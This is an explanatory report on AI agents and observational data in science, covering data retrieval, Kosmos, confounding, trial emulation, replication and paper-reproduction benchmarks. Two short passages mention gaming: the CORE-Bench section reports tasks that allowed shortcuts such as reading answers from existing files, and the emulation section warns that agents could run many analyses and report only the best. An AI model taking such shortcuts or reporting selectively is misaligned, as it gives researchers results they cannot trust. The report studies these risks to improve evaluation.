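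This is close to a form of hidden knowledge that Davies listed in 1989, a hidden correlation between factors. The correlation may not be very deep, since both properties depend heavily on how much water and salt a food contains, but it could help an engineer who has measured one and needs the other. Random extraction errors would tend to blur such a correlation rather than create one, so a consistent pattern is also some evidence that the agents read the numbers correctly. Food engineers helped them by choosing the sources and checking a sample by hand to compare ten language models for the job.

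### When an agent retrieves the wrong data

Agents can also fail to retrieve the data, even from a well-organized public database. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes VirBench, a test with 120 requests for virus sequences, such as all Ebola sequences above a certain length from people in Africa between two dates. Luebbert's team had worked out the correct number of sequences for each request by hand. Six AI systems had average accuracies from 16.9 to 91.3 percent.

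The same system could also give very different answers to the same request. The correct answer to the Ebola request was 266 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106 on its first attempt, 15 on its second and 5 on its third.

The team then used the sequences to estimate when the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa began, by working out when the viruses last shared an ancestor. The correct sequences gave January 2014. One of Sonnet 4's incomplete sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106 gave April 2014, a more dangerous error because it looks reasonable. That set left out the sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started.

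Most of the trouble came from the database. Its website offers filters that programs can't use directly, so an agent has to combine several sources and reproduce the filters itself. Large requests often stopped partway. When Luebbert and colleagues gave the agents a program that retrieves the data in a fixed way, every system scored above 90 percent and the best reached 99.7 percent. Newer models had done much better than older ones without this program, so the problem may soon disappear for this database. But a general search of stored data would have to handle thousands of databases, most of which have no correct answers to check against.

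### What Kosmos gets right and wrong

In November 2025, Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos, a system of agents that interprets data. A scientist gives Kosmos a data set and a goal. For up to 12 hours, its agents analyze the data and search the literature in parallel, adding what they find to a shared summary that guides the next round. In a typical run, they write about 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final report cites the code or paper it is based on.

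Mitchener and colleagues, in *Kosmos* (2025), had independent scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports:

| Type of statement | Number checked | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was much better at calculating than at interpreting the results. With only 19 interpretations, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths, but a gap in this direction is expected, because a reviewer can rerun code and compare the numbers, whereas an interpretation can be wrong even when every number in it is right. The interpretations are also the part that would count as new knowledge. Later models have probably improved on all of these figures.

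The team also presented seven discoveries. Three matched existing results by human scientists that Kosmos had not looked up during the run, and four were new. Like Swanson's cases, these are selected successes. Edison Scientific warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and recommended running it several times on the same question.

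### Why large searches produce false findings

Any system that tests enough relationships will find some that look significant. By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5 percent of the time. If someone tests 1,000 relationships and none of them is real, about 50 will still meet this standard. In the survey with 500 facts about each person, testing every pair would give more than 6,000 false positives even if none of the facts were related.

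Most of the significant results from a search can be false even when some of the tested relationships are real. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tested relationships are real and that the test detects 80 percent of them. At a 5 percent significance threshold, the search produces 40 true findings and about 48 false ones from the other 950. Nothing about an individual result shows whether it is true or false.

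The US government interviews and examines about 5,000 people a year for the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), and anyone can download the results. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to relate a single factor, such as one blood measurement, to a single health condition. About four of these papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

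The papers followed a template, and Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI tools and companies that produce papers for sale were behind many of them. Some authors had used only certain years or age groups without giving a reason, and each such choice is another chance to get a significant result. When Suchak and colleagues took 28 of the papers that dealt with depression and corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of the associations were still significant.

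The simplest correction divides the 5 percent standard by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it no more than once in 20,000 tries. This removes nearly all the false findings, along with many weak but real ones. It also requires knowing the number of tests, which is hard when hundreds of authors each run a few and publish only their positive results. A single AI system that went through the whole survey could keep a complete count, so in this respect it might do better than the researchers who have been using AI to write papers.

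Multiple testing is much less of a worry for Anthropic's search, although it covered far more data. Two random stretches of DNA match at about one letter in four, so the chance that they match at 200 letters in a row is about one in 10¹²⁰. Even a fairly loose match of that length, repeated many times in a row, could hardly arise by chance in a database of any size. The agents could also confirm the repeats by looking at the DNA, whereas a weak statistical association between a blood measurement and depression may be a fluke of the particular people surveyed.

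Researchers can filter out most chance findings by searching half the data and testing what they find on the other half. In the example with 1,000 relationships, suppose the test still detects 80 percent of the real ones in each half. Searching the first half would then produce the same 40 true findings and 48 false ones, and testing these on the second half would confirm about 32 of the true findings and only two or three of the false ones. But splitting the data protects only against chance. If depressed people exercise less, and exercise changes the blood measurement, the association will appear in both halves even if changing the measurement would not affect anyone's depression.

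## Observational records compared with randomized trials

Splitting a health survey in half can confirm that depression is correlated with a blood measurement, but not that changing the measurement would make anyone less depressed. To test that, researchers usually run a randomized trial, which assigns treatment by chance so that any other differences between the groups are also due to chance. A trial requires new observations, but stored records already describe what happened to many millions of patients who took one drug or another, and an analyst can sometimes use them to get the answer a trial would give.

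### Why an association can mislead

The main obstacle is *confounding*, in which a common cause of the treatment and the outcome makes them correlated. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are frail, and that over a year 40 percent of the frail patients and 10 percent of the others die, whether or not they take a drug. Doctors give the drug to 100 of the frail patients and 400 of the others, because frail people tolerate it badly. Then 16 percent of the people who take the drug die, compared with 34 percent of those who don't, so the drug appears to cut deaths by more than half even though it has no effect on them.

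An association also has no direction. Here is an invented survey of 1,000 people:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 60 | 440 |
| Don't exercise | 140 | 360 |

One explanation is that exercise prevents depression. Half the people exercise, and 12 percent of them become depressed, compared with 28 percent of the others. Another is that depression stops people from exercising. A fifth of the people are depressed, and 30 percent of them exercise, compared with 55 percent of the others. Both explanations fit the numbers in the table. But if the first is right, getting everyone to exercise would reduce the number of depressed people from 200 to 120, and if the second is right, the number would stay at 200.

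A larger survey wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same proportions at any sample size. Knowing which came first would help, but it wouldn't rule out a common cause such as chronic pain.

### The causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Doing covers questions such as whether aspirin will cure my headache, and imagining covers questions such as whether yesterday's headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

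In symbols, P(y | x) is the probability of y among people who happen to have x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone made everyone have x. In the survey, P(depressed | exercise) is 12 percent under both explanations. P(depressed | do(exercise)) is 12 percent under the first and 20 percent under the second.

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes it, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what an intervention would do. Better software can't get around this, so an analyst has to add an assumption about how the data arose.

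The theorem limits the record less than it might seem to, because the record includes the results of many trials and laboratory experiments. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that answering a question at one level of the hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. Trials and experiments provide information about the effects of interventions, which an AI could combine with observational data.

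### Three ways to add assumptions

The simplest assumption is that the records include every important common cause. The analyst can then *adjust* for those causes by comparing like with like. In the drug example, 40 percent of frail patients die with or without the drug, and so do 10 percent of the others, so the apparent benefit disappears. The general formula is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

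Here z is frailty, and the sum is over its possible values. The formula gives a death rate of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 25 percent, for both groups. Real studies adjust for many characteristics at once, often with a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics would get the treatment.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) explains that adjustment needs two conditions. Each treated person must have comparable untreated people in the data, and treatment must be as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. The analyst can check the first condition but can't directly check the second. One indirect check is a placebo test, which estimates the treatment's "effect" on something that happened before it. If the estimate is far from zero, the adjustment has probably missed something.

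Sometimes chance has already assigned the treatment, creating a *natural experiment*. For example, researchers can use lottery prizes to study how unearned money affects people's work. More generally, they can use an *instrument*, which is something that changes the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Genetic variants can serve as instruments because a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random.

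People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks, and for years many doctors hoped that raising HDL would prevent them. If a gene variant raises HDL and does nothing else relevant, then:

effect of HDL = difference in heart attacks between carriers and others ÷ difference in their HDL

In 2012 Voight and colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL. Carriers should have had about 13 percent fewer heart attacks as a result, but they had about as many as anyone else. In a trial reported the same year, the drug dalcetrapib raised HDL by roughly a third without preventing heart attacks. The genetic result was correct, and it came from blood samples and medical histories that researchers had mostly collected for other reasons. But suitable variants don't exist for most treatments, and many genes affect several things.

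*Target trial emulation* makes a different kind of improvement, by using the rules of a trial to organize the records:

1. Write the protocol of the randomized trial you would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments it compares, what counts as an outcome and how long follow-up lasts.
2. Find people in the records who were eligible on the day they started one of the treatments, and start the clock for each of them on that day.
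3. Adjust for differences between the groups on that day, to take the place of randomization.
4. Follow both groups forward and compare their outcomes as the trial would.

The second step prevents the common mistake of counting time before treatment as time on the drug. A patient who gets a prescription six months after a diagnosis must have survived those six months, so including them makes the drug look protective. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study of when to start dialysis. The study's emulation agreed with a trial that had found little difference in deaths between starting early and starting late, while analyses that got the timing wrong gave the opposite result. The third step still depends on the assumption that the records include the important common causes.

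### Job training and advertising

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde ran the first famous test of adjustment against the result of a randomized trial. The trial was part of the National Supported Work program, which in the 1970s provided up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and high school dropouts, and chose participants at random from those eligible. In the trial, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

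LaLonde kept the participants and replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys. In 1975, the men in one survey had earned an average of about $14,000 and those in the other about $19,000, compared with $3,000 for the male participants. LaLonde then tried the standard statistical adjustments of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many suggested that the training had greatly reduced earnings.

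Economists have argued about LaLonde's result ever since. Heckman and Hotz replied in 1989 that tests could rule out the worst methods, but many methods that passed still gave different estimates. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to keep only the survey members who resembled the participants. Their estimate for men whose 1974 earnings were also on record came close to the trial's result for that group, $1,794. Smith and Todd then showed that this success did not extend to LaLonde's full sample of men.

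Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data with ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning. After they removed people with no counterpart in the other group, the methods mostly agreed. With one survey as the comparison group, they also agreed with the trial. With the other, every estimate was negative, although the trial result for the same men was a gain of $306 (the samples were too small to rule out chance). The placebo test failed with both surveys, since participants appeared to have lost a lot of income in 1975 from training that had not yet begun. Dehejia and Wahba's success was therefore probably partly luck, and an analyst who didn't know the trial result would have had good reason not to trust their estimates.

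LaLonde had only a few facts about each person. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had more than 5,000 about each Facebook user, and 663 randomized advertising experiments to check their estimates against. To make those estimates, they ignored each experiment's control group and compared users who saw the advertisement with users who could have seen it but didn't. In the median experiment, advertising raised purchases by 5 percent. The better of their two methods gave a median estimate of 24 percent, and the other gave 64 percent.

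Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so the people who see it would have bought more than others even without seeing it. To correct for this, an analyst would need details of the auction that decides which advertisement appears, but platforms usually don't store them. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the methods. A more intelligent analyst, human or AI, would have the same problem without those details.

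### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Medicine's best-known disagreement between records and a trial concerns hormones after menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that a 1998 analysis of observational studies found that women who took estrogen with a progestin had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women, found 1.29 times the risk. (A study within the same trial produced the dementia results that undercut Swanson and Smalheiser's estrogen hypothesis.)

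As with dementia, the women who chose hormones may have been healthier or richer, but the observational studies also started follow-up too late. *Point*, an article on how to choose the start of follow-up, explains that the women were already taking hormones when these studies began. The extra risk is greatest in the first years of use, so most of these women had already passed the period of highest risk.

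In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed one of the original sources, the Nurses' Health Study, as a series of trials, each comparing women who were just starting hormones with eligible women who weren't. Women who started hormones had 1.42 times the risk of those who didn't in the first two years, and 0.96 times over the whole follow-up. The researchers concluded that the length of follow-up and the time since menopause could explain most of the disagreement with the trial.

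This is good evidence that the large protective effect came mainly from the design of the earlier analyses, since the women and their records were the same. It is weaker evidence that the records could have replaced the trial, because the plausible range for the first two years, 0.92 to 2.20, includes no effect, and Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result when they chose their design.

Researchers have since used the same approach on questions the trial did not address. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2024) emulated a series of trials in Swedish national registers to compare several kinds of hormone treatment. Women who started most of these treatments had no clear increase in cardiovascular disease, but those who started tibolone, a synthetic hormone, had about 1.5 times the risk.

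### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Analysts can't measure a common cause that is missing from the records, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the whole effect. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, call this number the *E-value*. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If treated people have twice the risk of an outcome, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden cause could account for the entire difference if it were 3.4 times as common among treated people and also multiplied the risk of the outcome by 3.4. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Both must remain after the analyst's adjustments for other factors, so a confounder that strong would often be hard to overlook.

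Small effects are much easier to explain away by confounding. Many useful drugs reduce the risk of a heart attack or stroke by about 15 percent, which is a risk ratio of 0.85. The E-value for a ratio below 1 is calculated from its inverse, here about 1.18, and comes to only about 1.6. Confounding by income or diet could easily be that strong. Observational records are therefore more trustworthy for very large effects than for the modest ones that most large trials are now designed to detect.

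The E-value also addresses only confounding. Part of the error in the early hormone studies came from starting follow-up too late, which can bias results without any hidden cause. Their ratio of 0.66 was therefore less reliable than its moderately reassuring E-value of 2.4 suggests.

### Emulating 32 drug trials

The largest planned comparison in medicine is RCT-DUPLICATE, which the US Food and Drug Administration funded. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. Before comparing outcomes for each trial, the team checked that there were enough patients and that the groups were similar, and registered a protocol. They adjusted for more than 100 patient characteristics.

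After seeing the results, the team divided the trials into 16 whose design they had been able to copy closely and 16 where they had not:

| | All 32 | Close copies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreed on statistical significance, at least partly | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's margin of error | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

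In EMPA-REG, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had 0.86 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. Adjustment moved the estimate from the observational records from 0.63 to 0.83, much closer to the trial result.

These numbers probably overstate how well records in general agree with trials, because the team chose trials that looked possible to emulate. Removing one or two unusual trials could also move the correlation to anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86. However, a single trial is an imperfect standard for judging the records. Two trials of the same blood thinner, one for clots in the legs and one for clots in the lungs, gave ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, while the records gave 0.75 and 0.67. The mismatch for lung clots may have been due to chance in the trial.

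Wang and colleagues reviewed a wider range of emulations, covering 106 comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 emulations that closely copied their trials. About 59 percent of the estimates were within 20 percent of the trial's. Ordinary observational studies agree less closely with trials. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* drew on 29 earlier reviews and found little difference from trials on average, but extreme differences in 43 percent of the individual comparisons.

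The failures in RCT-DUPLICATE suggest that records substitute best for a trial when it compares two drugs that doctors choose between for similar patients. The SAVOR-TIMI trial instead compared an expensive new diabetes drug with a placebo, and found no difference in risk. Insurance records have no placebo group, so the team used patients on a much cheaper drug for comparison. The new drug then appeared to cut the risk by 19 percent, probably because its users were wealthier, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth.

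The records must also include the start of treatment. Claims don't list drugs given in the hospital, so an emulation of a heart attack drug trial misses the first days, when much of the benefit may occur. The records must also capture the outcome well. Deaths and major bleeding generate bills, but symptoms often don't. In the April 2026 slides for Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, Wang and Schneeweiss list outcome measurement as a reason the emulation of a heart failure trial didn't match its result. The trial found a 20 percent reduction in risk, while the records showed none.

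Sometimes the trial and the records measure different things. In IMPACT, a trial of a three-drug inhaler for lung disease, patients had to stop their usual inhalers when they joined, and 38 percent had already been taking all three kinds of drug. Some of those assigned to fewer drugs may have got worse because they lost a treatment that worked. The new inhaler did better in the trial, while the alternative did better in the records. Both results might be of little use to a doctor choosing a patient's first inhaler.

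A published trial can also help analysts use records to study a question that no trial has answered. In a method called BenchExCal, they first emulate the published trial using the records and measure how far their result differs from the trial's. They then apply the same design to a new use of the drug and correct for an error of similar size. For example, they might emulate a trial of a blood thinner after hip replacement, then study the same drug after knee replacement. Nobody can test whether the error stays the same, but the assumption is reasonable for hip and knee replacement, and much less so for two unrelated diseases.

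### Predictions made before the trial reports

Nearly all of these comparisons share the weakness that the analysts could look up the trial's result. According to Wang and colleagues, every emulation in their review came after the trial's publication, and only 35 percent of the studies had a public protocol. An analyst who knows that the trial found 0.86 may keep looking for errors after getting 1.10 but stop after getting 0.85, without intending to cheat. Disappointing emulations may also go unpublished.

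An earlier study by Hemkens and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, examined observational research published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, the observational estimates of how treatments affected deaths were about 31 percent too favorable on average. Most of the observational research did not follow a trial protocol, so poorer methods may explain some of the gap.

The RCT-DUPLICATE team has done the fairer test on a small scale, by using records to predict seven trials that were still running. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's slides give the results for the six that have reported:

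| Trial | Ratio predicted from records | Trial result (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |
| CAROLINA | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) |
| SEPRA | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) |
| GRADE | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) |

The first four predictions are close enough to the trial results that chance could explain the differences, though PRONOUNCE ended early and its range is so wide that almost any prediction would have fitted. The SOUL prediction is the most impressive, because the records gave 0.54 before adjustment. The COBRRA-VTE prediction had the right direction but underestimated the effect, and the GRADE prediction missed a real difference. These results are respectable, but six trials are too few to give a reliable success rate.

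AI agents could make many more such predictions. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Mayo Clinic that turns a trial protocol into a working analysis of hospital records. In tests on complicated artificial databases, the system selected the right patients and produced all the required counts in 95.1 percent of attempts, after receiving one clarification. The system's language model succeeded in 60.4 percent of attempts when it had to search for the same written guidance itself. When Li and colleagues adapted another system, HealthFlow, to the largest database, its programs ran without crashing in 41 of 48 attempts but produced a fully correct set of patients and counts in only one.

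These tests measured whether the agents built the study correctly, which is necessary for matching a trial but doesn't guarantee it. Another proposed system, *TrialCalibre* (2026), would automate BenchExCal, including the comparison with a published trial. Automation also makes it easy to run many versions of an emulation and report only the best one, so the agents would need to register each analysis in advance.

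To avoid leakage, the agents would also have to predict the results of trials that are not yet published. One example is COBRRA-AF, the seventh trial in the table's series, which compares two blood thinners. The ratio predicted from the records is 0.69. If agents registered a prediction for every ongoing trial of drugs already in common use, the results would show within a few years how often the records could have replaced the trials.

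## Replication studies: whether published findings and methods can be relied on

An AI that combines two published findings usually has to take both on trust, whereas its prediction of a drug trial's result can be checked once the trial's results are reported. Researchers check findings by *replication*, which means testing the same claim again with different data. *Reproducing* a result is a weaker test because it repeats the original analysis on the original data. People who attempt replications learn how often findings hold up and how much the original papers left out.

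### How often findings replicate

SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, is one of the largest recent attempts to check whether published findings replicate. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One of its studies, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in psychology, economics and related fields. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the original.

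Counting each paper once, about 49 percent of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction as the original study. Another 40 percent found no clear effect, and 10 percent found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The researchers also tried 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 29 to 75 percent, so "about half" is a fair but imprecise summary.

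For 61 of the 157 papers whose effect sizes could be compared, the researchers ran the replication on existing data that the original study had not used. They got a significant result in the same direction about as often as the teams that collected new data. An AI could therefore test many published claims itself, at least in fields with plenty of surveys and government statistics.

Results are no better in biomedicine, where most literature-based discovery takes place. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, 56 laboratories tried to repeat a random sample of 60 experiments from Brazilian papers. The experiments used three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. The laboratories got valid results for 47 experiments, and between 15 and 45 percent of these replicated, depending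 on the criterion. On average, the original effects were about 60 percent larger than those in the replications.

An American project on cancer biology repeated 50 experiments, which included 158 effects. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) reports that 40 percent of the positive effects the project could score numerically replicated by at least three of five criteria. The median effect was 85 percent smaller in the replications than in the original papers.

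A replication rate can differ from the share of findings that are true, because a true finding can fail to replicate if the second laboratory makes a mistake or uses slightly different cells, and a false one can replicate by chance. Textbook facts are much more reliable than a typical new result, but a program that looks for neglected links will often depend on findings that only one team has reported.

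### Fabricated papers

Some published findings are fabricated. Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang examined the images in 20,621 biomedical papers and reported in 2016 that 3.8 percent of the papers contained improperly duplicated images. In at least half of those papers, the duplication looked deliberate.

Fraud is hard to detect from a paper alone. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, found false data in 44 percent of the 153 submitted trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data, but in 2 percent of the 373 trials for which he didn't. Carlisle requested some of the spreadsheets because he was already suspicious, which explains part of the difference. Even so, an AI that had only the text would probably miss most of the fraud.

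Companies called paper mills sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper mill products was doubling every year and a half, while the literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. (The false findings that come from mass analysis of one health survey are a different problem, since those data are real.)

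Paper mills are especially bad for literature searches because they reuse templates. Five fabricated papers that link the same gene to the same cancer look like five confirmations. Jennifer Byrne, who studies fraudulent genetics papers, has warned that paper mills can exploit little-studied genes, because few specialists know enough to object. A program that searches for overlooked connections would tend to pick out the same genes.

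### What unreliable premises do to a chain

If two independent premises each have a 60 percent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 36 percent. With three such premises, it falls to about 22 percent. The conclusion may still be true if a premise is false, as may have happened with baricitinib, but then the program reached it by chance.

Exaggerated effects also make the link inferred from a chain of findings look stronger than it is. In the simplest case, where A affects C only through B and all the relationships are linear, the correlation between A and C is the correlation between A and B multiplied by the correlation between B and C. If both are 0.25, the typical size in SCORE's original studies, A and C have a correlation of about 0.06, and a study would need around 2,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. If both are really 0.10, the correlation between A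 and C is 0.01, and the study would need nearly 80,000 people.

A conclusion is more likely to be sound when several chains of reasoning lead to it, as in the fish oil case. If three independent chains each have a 36 percent chance of resting on true premises, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one of them does.

Checking the premises helps more. Suppose that a replication succeeds 80 percent of the time when a claim is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, a successful replication raises the probability of a claim from 60 percent to:

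(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 92 percent

If both premises have passed such a test, the chance that both are true rises from 36 to 85 percent.

Replication works only if the second test is independent of the first. In 2019 Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with a large set of automated experiments. Claims from a single paper agreed with the experiments 19 percent more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers 46 percent more often. Claims from several papers held up better when the papers came from separate teams using different methods than when they came from teams with overlapping members using similar methods.

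A knowledge graph could apply this by counting independent teams instead of papers, and by giving less weight to papers that share authors, cell lines or data. But this would rank single-paper findings last, and those are the findings whose implications people are most likely to have missed.

An AI might instead judge a paper's reliability from its text. SCORE tested this, and The New York Times (2026) reports that the predictions were better than random but far from perfect. Andrew Tyner, one of the researchers, said, "It's still not that impressive."

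### What the cancer project had to ask

Even a true finding may be hard to use or check if the paper doesn't explain how to reproduce it. The best evidence comes from the early stages of the cancer project (2013–2020), whose team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that they could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 using only the published paper and its supplements.

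The replication team had only a few questions about 17 experiments, but needed what they classed as strong or extreme clarification for 39. The papers often omitted catalog numbers for materials, how densely the cells were growing, how much liquid to inject into a mouse, or how many days to wait before measuring a tumor.

The team wrote to the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments. For 32 percent, they were no help at all or didn't answer. When the team asked for details, one reply was that "a standard procedure was used". The team also asked for materials such as cell lines for 136 experiments, and the authors offered to share some for 94 of them. In one case, the legal agreement for sending a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made the DNA itself.

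| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Planned | 193 |
| Protocol complete from the paper alone | 0 |
| Protocol published after peer review | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Needed no change to the protocol | 25 |
| Completed | 50 |

Besides the experiments lost to missing information, the team dropped some workable ones to save money for others. The work was expensive and slow, taking an average of 197 weeks from choosing a paper to publishing the result.

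The last three rows of the table are more worrying. The team began with protocols that outside experts had reviewed, and often had the original materials and the authors' advice, but two-thirds of the experiments still didn't work as written. In one, mice received tumor cells engineered to glow so that researchers could follow the disease. The tumors grew, but the team detected no light until it had selected brighter cells and changed the schedule. Another experiment, on brain cancer, required at least 80 percent of the cells to take up a gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the authors' suggestions, but never reached 80 percent and gave up. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers whose replications the team couldn't finish. Four of those replications yielded no experimental results.

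Such failures leave the original claim untested. Either the first team did something nobody wrote down, or the experiment never worked as described, and a reader can't tell which.

Some of the details that papers omit would be easy to include. In 2013 Nicole Vasilevsky and colleagues checked whether 238 biomedical papers gave enough information for readers to identify the exact antibodies, cell lines, animals and other materials used. The papers didn't give enough for 54 percent of the materials. Papers in prestigious journals were no better. An antibody's name often says only which protein it is supposed to bind, and several companies may sell different antibodies for that protein, some of which don't work. Many journals now encourage authors to give each material a permanent identification number, but this doesn't help with older papers.

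### Details that nobody knew mattered

Authors can't report a detail if they don't realize that it affects the result. William Hines and colleagues described such a case in 2014. Laboratories in Berkeley and Boston were collaborating on a study of human breast tissue. Both broke the tissue into single cells and sorted them by the proteins on their surfaces, but they kept getting different mixtures of cells. They compared instruments, antibodies and samples for about a year, and found the cause when scientists from the two laboratories worked side by side. One group stirred the tissue vigorously to separate the cells, and the other rocked it gently for much longer.

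Three American laboratories that test whether chemicals lengthen the lives of roundworms got conflicting early results, even though they had tried to use the same methods. Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips, who ran the laboratories, wrote in 2017 that one counted a worm's age from when the egg was laid and another from when it hatched, and that the staff differed in how gently they moved the worms. After the laboratories standardized such details, their results agreed well. But repeated trials in the same laboratory still varied considerably, for reasons nobody had identified.

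The sociologist Harry Collins brought the idea of *tacit knowledge* into the study of replication. In the early 1970s he interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. He reported in a 1974 paper that no one had succeeded from written information alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with someone who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges, and talking to a well-informed person who had never built one was not enough.

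Some of the knowledge that passed between the teams was tacit only because nobody understood it yet. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short. People who copied a working laser closely might get this right without knowing why, but people who followed a circuit diagram might not, because a diagram doesn't show wire length. Once physicists understood the reason, they could write it down.

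### AI agents that reproduce computational papers

Computational research should be the easiest kind to reproduce, because a computer can repeat the whole procedure without any new observation.

AI agents have largely mastered the simplest kind of replication, rerunning a paper's code on its data. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent given the code and data can install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. After the grading was corrected, the maintainers announced in Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* that the test was solved.

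Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that 20 of the 45 hard tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading an answer from an existing file. They fixed or removed these tasks and added others, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the new version. In a small randomized experiment on other papers, people working with an agent finished in about half the time.

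However, the agents assessed their own work poorly. Five OpenAI models solved 93 percent of the tasks on average, but their average stated confidence was only 32 percent, and their confidence did not predict which answers were right. An AI checking thousands of papers would need to detect when a reproduction had failed.

CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code is available and known to run. When the SCORE researchers had to write their own code, they matched the original results exactly less than half the time, according to The New York Times. Other tests therefore withhold the code. In PaperBench, agents have to rebuild machine learning experiments from the paper. The best agent scored 21 percent when OpenAI released the test in 2025. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters* gives a score of 93 for Qwen3.8-Max.

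Scores are much lower in other sciences. *PRBench* (March 2026) found that no agent could reproduce a physics paper from start to finish. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) covers 93 computational experiments in fields such as antenna design, chemistry, biology and robotics. An agent has to set up each experiment in specialized software, and the graders rerun its work from scratch.

| Test | Task | Best result |
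|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, corrected version | Run the authors' code | 100% of tasks |
| PaperBench | Rebuild machine learning experiments | Score of 93 |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Rebuild experiments in specialized scientific software | 14% of tasks in full, average score 59% |

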